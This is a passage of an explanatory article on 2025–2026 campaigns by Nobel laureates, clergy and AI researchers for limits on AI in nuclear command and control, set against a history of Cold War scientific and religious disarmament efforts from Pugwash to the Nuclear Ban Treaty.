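# Religious leaders, Nobel laureates and other public figures in campaigns on AI and nuclear risk

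## Who joins these campaigns and what they are trying to prevent

On 16 July 2026, in Rome's city hall, Nobel laureates, clergy, former heads of state and AI researchers signed a joint declaration on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons. Mares reports in *Nobel laureates call pope’s encyclical a ‘clarion call’* that they had spent the previous two days in closed meetings in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. The signatories asked governments for a treaty limiting the use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons.

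The Rome assembly was the largest of several similar efforts. Since 2025, coalitions of people from science, religion, politics and other fields have issued joint public appeals for limits on military AI. In July 2025, the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War brought laureates and nuclear experts together in Chicago. That September, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for "red lines" on AI at the United Nations, which Newser covered in *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI*. On 4 December 2026, a summit of peace laureates, also in Rome, ended by requesting a binding AI treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Zazoom's *Summit Nobel per la Pace appello finale* (2026), a digest of Vatican News coverage.

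### From a warning to an order

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the public detail concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, includes one estimate that the American architecture consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

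If another state fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the launch and ground-based radars would detect the missiles in flight. Another system would combine the data to assess whether an attack was occurring. This design follows a principle specialists call dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one type of sensor should not raise the alarm by itself.

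The president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2018). Advisers set out the options, but the president alone decides. The advisers must then transmit and carry out whatever order the president gives to the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

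A president who wants the option of launching before incoming missiles land has ten minutes to decide, but that is the extreme case. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks in other crises. Shanahan is a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

### Where AI could enter

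AI could enter this chain at the sensors, in the advice or at the launch itself.

Software could sort satellite and radar data and flag whatever looks like a missile. Shanahan acknowledges that AI could improve early warning, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists planning and predictive maintenance as possible uses. But dual phenomenology works because satellites and radars fail in different ways. If the same model interpreted both, a single flaw could spoil both readings, and the two sources would still look independent to the people in the conference.

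In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) told the July assembly that algorithms could draw up the list of countermoves that a president with little time receives as advice. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

Automated launch would remove humans from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have publicly renounced it, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Shanahan considers automated launch the gravest of the risks, but he also thinks governments understand it well and could ban it fairly easily.

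It is hard to establish from public sources how far any of this has gone. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. Six months later the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress, in a line Kimball quotes, that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), goes further in Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), arguing that integration is well underway and that nobody can reverse it. The commander, however, was talking about analysing large streams of data, which fits Shanahan's account of indirect use but does not establish that a model now sits between a warning sensor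 and the president.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that patrols a stretch of road and strikes whatever its software classes as an enemy vehicle. In conventional war, such choices arise many times a day across many units, whereas in the American system one person decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Diplomats also handle autonomous weapons separately from nuclear weapons, in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

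The coalitions sometimes address autonomous weapons and nuclear risk together. The December summit's declaration asked for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned of nuclear escalation. The July text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), however, focuses on nuclear command and never uses the term "autonomous weapons".

It sometimes makes sense to treat AI and nuclear risk together. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons loitering near another state's missile launchers could make that state doubt whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, and so tempt it to fire early. He also objects to the Pentagon's plan to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems. If both use the same network, a cyberattack aimed at tanks and aircraft could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal.

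### What meaningful human control demands

Campaigners on both AI and nuclear risk call for "meaningful human control", by which they mean that a person with enough information, time and authority decides on the use of force. Nobody has settled what counts as enough. Participants at Castel Gandolfo kept returning to how to define the term, according to *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, an account by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that helped to run the event.

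Governments more often promise a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that in nuclear practice this has meant a person who verifies what the command system reports, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. Verifying the reports is as important as making the decision, and it is the part that AI could reduce to a formality.

In one hypothetical case, a president has eight minutes left to decide how to respond to a possible attack. One model has flagged the satellite data as a launch, another has discarded some radar returns as noise, and a third has ranked four possible responses and dropped a fifth. The president reads the summary, picks the second response on the list and gives the order. This complies with the rule against automated launch because a human made the final decision. But the president never saw the discarded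 radar returns or learned that there was a fifth response. Meaningful human control requires authority, information and time, and the rule protected only authority.

Even a president who could ask for the underlying data might not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, sometimes over one's own judgement. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, and a missile warning typically involves all three.

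AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, by contrast, that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to surrender a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly, and that Biden and Xi reached their agreement easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative. This seems right about launch decisions. It is less convincing about the information leaders receive, because Shanahan worries that they may not know AI has shaped it, and even a confident leader cannot overrule an influence they don't know about. The argument is also awkward for campaigners, because if the 2024 pledge required no concession from either president, more pledges like it would be weak evidence that anyone's conduct had changed.

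### Where the participants' standing comes from

More than 200 people took part in the July assembly. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that they included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations and 20 leading figures in AI. The assembly was named after the laureates, though they made up only about one in seven participants.

Science laureates owe their standing to a discovery, usually one unrelated to AI or nuclear weapons. For example, David Gross won the 2004 physics prize for work on the force that binds quarks together, and Arthur McDonald shared the 2015 prize for showing that neutrinos have mass. Science laureates are also the easiest to gather in large numbers. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), 104 Nobel laureates signed the 2024 Mainau Declaration on nuclear weapons.

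Peace laureates are a more mixed group. Ressa won for journalism. Jody Williams won for the campaign to ban landmines, so her expertise is in getting weapons treaties written. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) lists Williams on a panel with an ambassador, Alexander Kmentt, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Some peace laureates are organisations. IPPNW, which won in 1985, and Pugwash, which won in 1995, have worked on nuclear weapons for decades, and *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (de Carvalho, 2026) reports that both sent speakers.

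AI scientists' standing comes from their work on the technology. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the July participants. They know how models fail but not necessarily how a warning centre works, and an arms control analyst may have the opposite gap.

The campaigns include clergy, who speak as religious leaders, and former heads of state and government, who know firsthand how cabinets make decisions. Clarke mentions religious leaders from several faiths, but the clergy Mares names are all Catholic, most of them cardinals. Among the former heads of state and government, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia spoke in July, and Enrico Letta of Italy and Mary Robinson of Ireland signed the red lines call, though none of the three led a nuclear-armed state.

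Survivors of the atomic bombings speak from experience that no other participant has. Catholic Review reported that Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese survivors' organisation, sent a video message to the Chicago assembly. Celebrities bring the campaigns an audience. The actress Sharon Stone attended the July meeting as an honorary peace ambassador. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, an earlier appeal by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, lists the musician will.i.am among its drafters.

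Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, another drafter of that appeal, is both an AI scientist and a Nobel laureate. He helped invent the methods behind modern AI and won the 2024 physics prize for that work. This combination is rare, so a headline about "Nobel laureates" warning of AI can mislead, because the term covers both Hinton and a neutrino physicist. Santos is a peace laureate as well as a former president, and Nihon Hidankyo received the 2024 peace prize. Paolo Benanti, who coordinated the scientific side of the appeal, is a Franciscan friar who studies the ethics of technology.

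Organisers' labels do not always show participants' expertise. *Speakers* (2026), the World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace's programme page for the December meeting, has separate headings for peace laureates, science laureates and Nobel organisations. It lists Stuart Russell, one of the best-known computer scientists working on AI safety, under "Moderators & speakers", together with an artist and a radio host.

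### The Holy See and its encyclicals

The Vatican hosted the July assembly and differs from every other participant because the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, signs treaties and takes part in UN diplomacy. It was the first to join the 2017 Nuclear Ban Treaty, as the Peace and Health Blog points out. The treaty prohibits nuclear weapons outright, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Unlike a campaign group such as IPPNW, the Holy See can ratify what delegates agree at a treaty conference as well as lobby them. However, it gives up little by joining because it has no nuclear weapons.

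Popes also teach through encyclicals, which are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. An encyclical is a formal letter giving guidance on how Church doctrine applies to political, social and ethical questions, as JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* explains. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026, deals with the human person in the age of AI, and the July organisers took it as their inspiration. The Church asks Catholics to assent to encyclicals, but they have no legal force over any government.

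Hosting the assembly did not commit the Holy See to the declaration, which the participants adopted in their own name. On 2 December, the pope received the peace laureates, including José Ramos-Horta, the serving president of Timor-Leste. In *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace* (Leo XIV, 2026), he urged them to extend their work to the responsible development and use of AI, but he proposed no particular rule on weapons.

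Some participants have said what they think such a mixture achieves. Brian Schmidt, a physics laureate who helped to organise the Chicago assembly, credits the Vatican with convening people whom perhaps nobody else could have brought together. He also reckons that he might reach a million people and the pope two billion (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). Gross places his hopes in public pressure, and told reporters in Rome that young people would be marching in the streets again if they knew the danger. Counts of signatures or followers cannot test these claims about cause and effect, or show what each kind of participant adds. People who hear the pope might keep the opinions they had, and a government that adopts a rule after an appeal may have planned to adopt it anyway.

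## Scientists, clergy and nuclear weapons from 1955 to 2017

Today's organisers copy Cold War campaigns, and historians have had decades to study what those campaigns changed. They can compare participants' memories with papers from Moscow archives, and they know how each negotiation ended. But Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, warn that many relevant papers remain classified, and that it is hard to trace a government decision back to an informal talk between scientists. They cite a distinction between influencing a government's policy directly and changing the climate of opinion in which the government makes it. Cold War campaigners tried both, often through different people.

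### Two appeals in July 1955

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than its designers expected. It equalled 15 million tons of TNT, or about a thousand Hiroshima bombs, according to von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*. Radioactive fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, outside the area the Americans had closed to shipping. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. The two superpowers had moved to hydrogen bombs quickly and in secret, but after the test newspapers around the world wrote about the weapons, and scientists began to dispute official claims that fallout posed little danger.

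The philosopher Bertrand Russell responded by releasing a manifesto on 9 July 1955, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Ten of the eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, counting the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who received his prize forty years later. They wrote that the future of the human race was in doubt and asked scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger. Only one of them, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Soviet bloc. But Russell had worked on the text with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist who headed a Communist-led federation of scientists. Russell knew this could make the project look aligned with the Communists, and he insisted that the conference have no link to the federation or any other organisation.

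Six days later, 18 laureates signed the Mainau Declaration during their annual meeting at Lindau, in southern Germany. Accounts differ on who started it. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024) names the scientists Otto Hahn and Max Born, while Google Arts & Culture credits Werner Heisenberg, whom Albert Schweitzer had inspired on a visit to Lindau the year before. Schweitzer was a theologian and doctor who had won the peace prize for his work at a hospital in Gabon, so the scientists' appeal may have owed something to a religious figure.

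The Mainau signatories conceded that fear of nuclear weapons might be keeping the peace for the moment. In a passage that Environmental History's *This Day in History* reprints, they called it a delusion to think that fear could prevent war for long. Hahn hoped the appeal would get political leaders to negotiate. According to the Max Planck Society's *Quote from the Mainau Declaration of 1955*, 52 people eventually signed and the public strongly approved, but Hahn's hope was not fulfilled and the arms race grew.

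Russell's manifesto had a more visible result than the Mainau Declaration. The difference is more likely due to what each group requested than to the fame of the signatories, since both texts had many famous names and Born signed both. Russell's group asked for a conference, which scientists could organise themselves, whereas the laureates at Mainau asked governments to renounce force.

### Fallout and the test ban

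By 1957 much of the campaigning concerned nuclear tests, which were doing harm in peacetime. That April, Radio Oslo broadcast Schweitzer's appeal to end them. The American chemist Linus Pauling, one of Russell's signatories, started a petition for a complete ban on testing. Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* reports that 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks and 11,000 scientists worldwide within a few months. Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace* describes a narrower appeal from the same year, in which 18 German nuclear scientists, including Hahn and Heisenberg, urged West Germany to do without nuclear weapons.

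Fallout gave people a personal reason to care. Roughly half the radioactivity from the Bravo test rose into the stratosphere and fell worldwide over several years. Parents worried most about strontium-90, which lodges in growing bones and teeth, especially after researchers in St. Louis surveyed baby teeth for it. Pauling and Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, were more concerned about carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Both estimated that it would eventually cause millions of cancers and genetic defects.

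Sakharov had far better access to power than any petitioner. He asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold fewer large nuclear tests, but Khrushchev ignored him. Sakharov later became a dissident.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's research on what protest contributed to this, which used detailed case studies and a statistical test of protest and American policy. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as Atoms for Peace, a plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Protest in America and abroad convinced his administration that talks would have to put testing first. Knopf finds that protesters had little influence over the terms once serious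 negotiations began, but became useful again at the end, when President John F. Kennedy needed Senate votes to ratify the treaty.

The terms of the 1963 treaty fit this finding. The protesters had wanted a complete ban, but Moscow would not accept the American demand for at least eight on-site inspections a year, so underground testing continued. Von Hippel, a physicist who later worked on arms control with Soviet colleagues, calls the result an environmental treaty, not an arms control treaty. The superpowers stopped the tests that frightened the public but kept those their weapons designers needed, which supports the view that they gave up only what they could spare. It does not refute Knopf's claim about the agenda, because Eisenhower would have preferred to discuss something else.

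Scientists who met privately also claim part of the credit. British Pugwash (2025) says that American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting developed the idea of the "black box", a sealed instrument that would detect underground explosions and so reduce the need for visiting inspectors. The idea may have helped to keep the talks going, but the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so the boxes were not needed. The pressure that put testing on the agenda came mainly from the public.

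### Pugwash and the argument about missile defence

The conference that Russell's group had asked for took place in July 1957. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. In principle, they came as individuals, without instructions from their governments. They wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in contact across the Cold War divide and educate the public, though they often avoided publicity. Rotblat, who ran the organisation for its first sixteen years, said in 1958 that holding the meetings was as important as the subjects discussed.

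Eaton paid for the early Pugwash conferences, but he was friendly with Khrushchev, accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize and enjoyed publicity. The organisers eventually broke with him to protect their neutrality, then struggled to replace his money. The *History of Philanthropy literature review*, a 2019 summary of research on Pugwash's funding, reports that the American branch estimated it needed $50,000 for 1963 and in most years had to manage on about half that. Breaking with Eaton did not end suspicions of bias. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls that American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

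Historians' strongest case for Pugwash's influence concerns missile defence. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American scientists argued that interceptors were dangerous, even though they kill nobody. If one side built a defence, the other's cheapest response would be to add warheads until it could overwhelm the interceptors, which would speed up the arms race. Interceptors would also make a crisis more dangerous. If two countries each had 1,000 missiles and 200 interceptors, neither could stop a full attack. But if one of them struck first and destroyed 850 of the other's missiles, it would face a reply of only 150, and its interceptors might stop them all. Both sides would know this, so each would have a reason to fire first.

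Emanuel Adler, a political scientist whose work Evangelista cites, traces this reasoning to a small community of American arms control experts. In his account, they first changed expectations in Washington, their ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and both governments wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These experts were well connected. The slides for Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, list Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, both future national security advisers, among the participants in a Harvard and MIT seminar around 1960.

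Evangelista, whose 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* is still the leading study of these contacts, points out that the Soviet scientists did not at first accept that each side should stay vulnerable so that both would be deterred. Much of the persuasion happened in a smaller Soviet-American group that met after the main conferences from 1961 to 1975.

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani tests each claim in Evangelista's case separately. She finds strong evidence that the meetings changed scientists' minds. For example, the head of the Soviet delegation was apparently deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after attributed the change to the informal meetings in between.

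The evidence that Soviet scientists then influenced their leaders is weaker. They had personal connections to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, and to others who decided on arms control, but there is very little record of what they told them. According to Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might have hoped. The most explicit document he found is a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban and the missile defence treaty. He was also asking the authorities to keep supporting the group, so he had a reason to overstate its influence.

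Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They may have concluded that interceptors would never work well, in which case they lost little by accepting a limit. Brezhnev wanted some kind of arms control agreement with Washington. Even without the scientists, his government would have heard the strategic argument from American officials. Rani thinks it is about equally likely that the leaders would have signed anyway and that the scientists' advice was crucial.

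*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) gives Pugwash and its Soviet-American offshoot much of the credit for the treaty's intellectual and political foundations. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) describes the organisation's impact on world politics as "modest". Rani also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither country had near-term plans for a full national defence. She thinks its main benefit was to improve relations and make later agreements easier.

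In the United States, the Army decided to put its own interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, armed with nuclear warheads of up to five megatons. Von Hippel says it was only after residents objected that Congress started listening to the scientists who had been saying the system would be easy to defeat, and that President Richard Nixon eventually traded it for limits on the Soviet one. Scientists' private access to Soviet leaders and public pressure in the United States thus both contributed to the 1972 treaty. Evangelista finds more generally that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a hearing.

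### What governments wanted from the meetings

The Soviet government tolerated Pugwash because it hoped to spread propaganda through the conferences. It controlled who could attend and monitored those who did. At least one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. These controls had loosened by the time missile defence came up, but officials still paid attention. Rani describes a 1967 conference at which a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on interceptors and a Soviet military official argued against them. The disagreement reached political leaders, and that December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the smaller Soviet-American group.

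The US government also interfered, though less. At times members of the US delegation kept in close contact with the White House, partly because this made Soviet scientists take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one government advisory board from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. China's government controlled the Chinese delegation and used it to advance state interests.

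Monitoring makes it hard to call the participants independent, but it makes their influence more plausible, since officials who read reports on a meeting learn what people argued there. Evangelista thinks the KGB agent could have reported directly to the top leadership. Millionshchikov wrote that the meetings mattered because participants could unofficially inform the government bodies that handled these questions. But the channel depended on Moscow's permission, and Moscow could have closed it by refusing to let its scientists travel.

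### Physicians and a letter from the Pope

In 1980, as US-Soviet relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, doctors in Boston founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Two of them, the cardiologists Bernard Lown and James Muller, already had Soviet colleagues. Lown's friend Yevgeny Chazov was a deputy health minister and one of Brezhnev's doctors. Muller spoke fluent Russian and kept a diary, which is the main source for *Origins of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Abrams, 1994).

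The founders worried from the start about looking like Soviet tools. In March 1980 more than 700 doctors and other citizens signed a newspaper advertisement addressed to Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter. Only Brezhnev replied. On the way to collect his answer from the Soviet embassy, Helen Caldicott, who led an allied American physicians' group, wanted to criticize the White House for its silence. Muller refused to board the plane until she promised not to. The Soviet ambassador offered support for a joint conference but did not issue a formal invitation, because critics might call it propaganda.

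American and Soviet founders met in Geneva that December and nearly split permanently. To show the Soviet doctors the opposition he faced, Muller read out letters from American physicians who had declined to join. One physician wondered whether Moscow would use the project to make itself look peace-loving. Mikhail Kuzin, a Soviet surgeon, started shouting, drew a map of American bases around his country and, as Lown remembered it, walked out. Muller sat next to him at dinner, and the two sides eventually agreed to discuss only medicine, not politics.

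The agreement held, and IPPNW grew from a first congress of about seventy delegates in March 1981 to 145,000 members in 41 national branches by the end of 1985. According to IPPNW Peace and Health Blog's *Personal memories of a war that did not happen* (2024), delegations that visited the Soviet Union from 1983 onwards usually met senior military and political figures, who said they expected a large American attack. But because IPPNW stayed out of politics, it said nothing about Sakharov, whom the Soviet authorities had sent into internal exile, and critics never forgave it for this silence. Others questioned the doctors' expertise. The Harvard Crimson's *Contra Pipes* (1985) is a letter answering the historian Richard Pipes, who had said that physicians had no competence in the subject.

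Muller told the July 2026 assembly that critics attacked IPPNW as a tool of the communists when it began (Muller, 2026, *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*). John Paul II, a Pole widely known as an anti-communist, then sent a letter of support to the first congress. Muller read it aloud at the press conference, and he says it "silenced the charge". John Paul knew less than the doctors about burns or radiation sickness, but he could give them political cover because it was hard to believe that he would help the Kremlin.

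This is a participant's recollection, given 45 years after the event to an audience that included cardinals. Abrams mentions a papal message to the 1985 congress but none in 1981, although he left out a good deal of the diary. He also describes later criticism of IPPNW, so "silenced" is too strong. When IPPNW won the peace prize in 1985, some American newspapers called the award fraudulent on the grounds that Chazov spoke for the Kremlin. It then emerged that Chazov had signed a letter denouncing Sakharov in 1973. The leaders of ten European Christian Democratic parties, including the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl, asked the Nobel committee to reconsider, though they might have been expected to listen to a pope. The pope's letter may well have got Muller through a difficult press conference, but it did not protect IPPNW from later criticism.

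### The Vatican's own scientists

The Catholic Church had spoken against the arms race since at least 1963, when John XXIII called for nuclear disarmament in his encyclical *Pacem in Terris*. John Paul II also sent scientists to make the case in person. The pope has a body of scientific advisers, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members need not be Catholic.

In 1981 the Academy drew up a statement on the medical effects of nuclear war. It concluded, as quoted in Physics Today, that any such war would cause death and disease on a scale medicine could not treat, so prevention was the only remedy. Pope John Paul II asked the leaders of four nuclear powers to receive delegations. Time's *Nuclear pacifists question the “just war” theory* reports that the scientists met Ronald Reagan, François Mitterrand, Margaret Thatcher and Brezhnev on successive days. The Pope also raised nuclear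 weapons with the United Nations in a letter to the president of the General Assembly (*Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani*, 1981).

In September 1982 the Academy brought together the presidents of national science academies, who presented the Pope with a Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War. They wrote that science could offer no real defence against the consequences of such a war, and appealed to religious leaders, among others, to explain to the public what was at stake. The dean of Harvard's School of Public Health wrote in a letter, held by the National Library of Medicine, that the scientists were virtually unanimous. The meeting is the closest Cold War precedent for the Rome assembly of 2026, because the Vatican hosted it and scientists wrote the declaration.

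No other campaign of the period had such good access to so many leaders at once, but these accounts establish only that a meeting took place. Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in March 1983, about six months after the academy presidents said that science offered no real defence.

### The freeze, the bishops and Gorbachev

Reagan took office wanting to build new nuclear weapons before negotiating about them. In response, the nuclear freeze movement demanded that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and it held a mass demonstration in New York on 12 June 1982. Clergy were prominent in the wider movement. According to Time, Lutheran, Calvinist and Catholic clergy were among the early organisers of the protests in Europe.

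In May 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States published a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They condemned attacks on cities and could see no situation in which starting a nuclear war, even a limited one, would be justified. They accepted deterrence only as a temporary arrangement on the way to disarmament. Their recommendations included an end to all nuclear tests and verifiable agreements to halt new weapons, which came close to endorsing the freeze. The bishops had spent more than two years on the letter, publishing drafts and consulting officials, and Reagan's staff took it seriously enough to write to them with objections.

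The bishops' effect on policy is hard to separate from that of the movement around them. Knopf concludes that the movement as a whole never won the freeze, but pushed Reagan into talks with Moscow earlier than he had intended and made his administration hurry to prepare proposals. He says there is also some evidence that it drew out Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. As with the test ban, mass pressure had much more effect on whether and when governments negotiated than on what they agreed.

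The Soviet side changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Evangelista records that Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists gave advice in Moscow that April. Soviet officials were saying that there could be no disarmament while Reagan pursued missile defence. Stone told them to reverse this reasoning, because once both countries were cutting their missiles, Americans would see no need to pay for a defence. Soviet diplomats could not easily have got this explanation of Congress from their American counterparts.

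Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, without waiting for the United States. His adviser Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist, invited an American environmental group to verify the halt. In 1986 American seismologists, acting as private citizens, set up instruments about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A dispute over inspections had prevented a complete test ban in 1963. Congressman Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the House of Representatives, which voted that year to join the Soviet moratorium. The Senate stopped American testing in 1992, and the treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996.

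As with missile defence, campaigners influenced policy through private access in Moscow and through public politics in Washington. But the Moscow route depended on a leader who could decide policy alone. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that after 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, campaigners there became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted.

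The *History of Philanthropy literature review* cites Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, as arguing that the movement heavily influenced Gorbachev's approach to the Cold War. It also reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's remark is better evidence than campaigners' own memories because he made the decisions, though he was also being gracious to an old campaigner.

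Other scholars start from what the Soviet Union needed. Snyder (1988) argued at the time that Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy, which required cheaper military policies and calmer relations with the West, and that he and his allies adopted strategic ideas that suited this programme. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Moscow but only a few sketchy accounts of its economic constraints. Some of the literature is also partisan. Herbert Abrams, who praised Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* in a review for giving campaigners their due (Abrams 2001), was one of the Boston doctors who founded IPPNW.

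Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race, rough equality between the two arsenals and memories of the Second World War among the causes of restraint. Economic trouble explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons better than it explains why he stopped nuclear testing unilaterally and let American seismologists in to check. The scientists' contribution to those last two decisions is easier to see. The later fall in warhead numbers is a poor measure of anyone's influence. Muller credits both the popular movement and the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

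### The Nuclear Ban Treaty

After the Cold War, campaigners built a broader coalition, which IPPNW had begun to do before the war ended. In 1988 Lown wrote to Schindler, a prominent American rabbi, that he was inviting religious leaders of many faiths to the next congress and that Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, was interested in coming (Lown and Schindler, 1988). In 2007 IPPNW helped found the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which sought a treaty banning the weapons outright.

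ICAN and its allies among governments began their push for a ban with conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, where experts told diplomats what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and food supplies. Doctors had made a similar argument in the 1980s, but the audience was now mostly officials from states without nuclear weapons. Those states could call negotiations at the United Nations by majority vote, and in July 2017, 122 of them adopted the Nuclear Ban Treaty. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

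The Holy See voted for the treaty, then signed and ratified it on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature. Muller calls the Holy See the first nation to sign, although Guyana and Thailand also signed and ratified that day. By then the Vatican was abandoning the conditional acceptance of deterrence that the American bishops had defended in 1983.

Campaigners have a stronger claim to credit for this treaty than for any of the Cold War agreements, because they asked for a ban and got one, and no superpower was pursuing it for its own reasons. The treaty's effect on nuclear arsenals is much harder to find. Knopf notes that supporters knew the nuclear-armed states and their formal allies would stay out, and hoped instead to strengthen the norm against the weapons over time. He suggests that the earlier conferences may have reduced the risk of nuclear war more than the treaty has, at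 least in the short run, because officials who learn what the weapons do may become more careful. He acknowledges that this is speculation. A practical difficulty is that the officials who most need to learn about the weapons' effects work for governments that have refused to join the treaty.

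## How the Chicago and Rome declarations were made

The Nobel laureates and experts who met in Chicago in July 2025 addressed a list of steps directly to the governments of the nuclear-armed states, whereas the campaigners behind the Nuclear Ban Treaty had negotiated it without those states. A year later, many of the Chicago organisers went to the Vatican and brought in more clergy and AI researchers. The declaration they produced there covered many more subjects than Chicago's, but its main demand on AI was less specific.

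### From Lindau to Chicago

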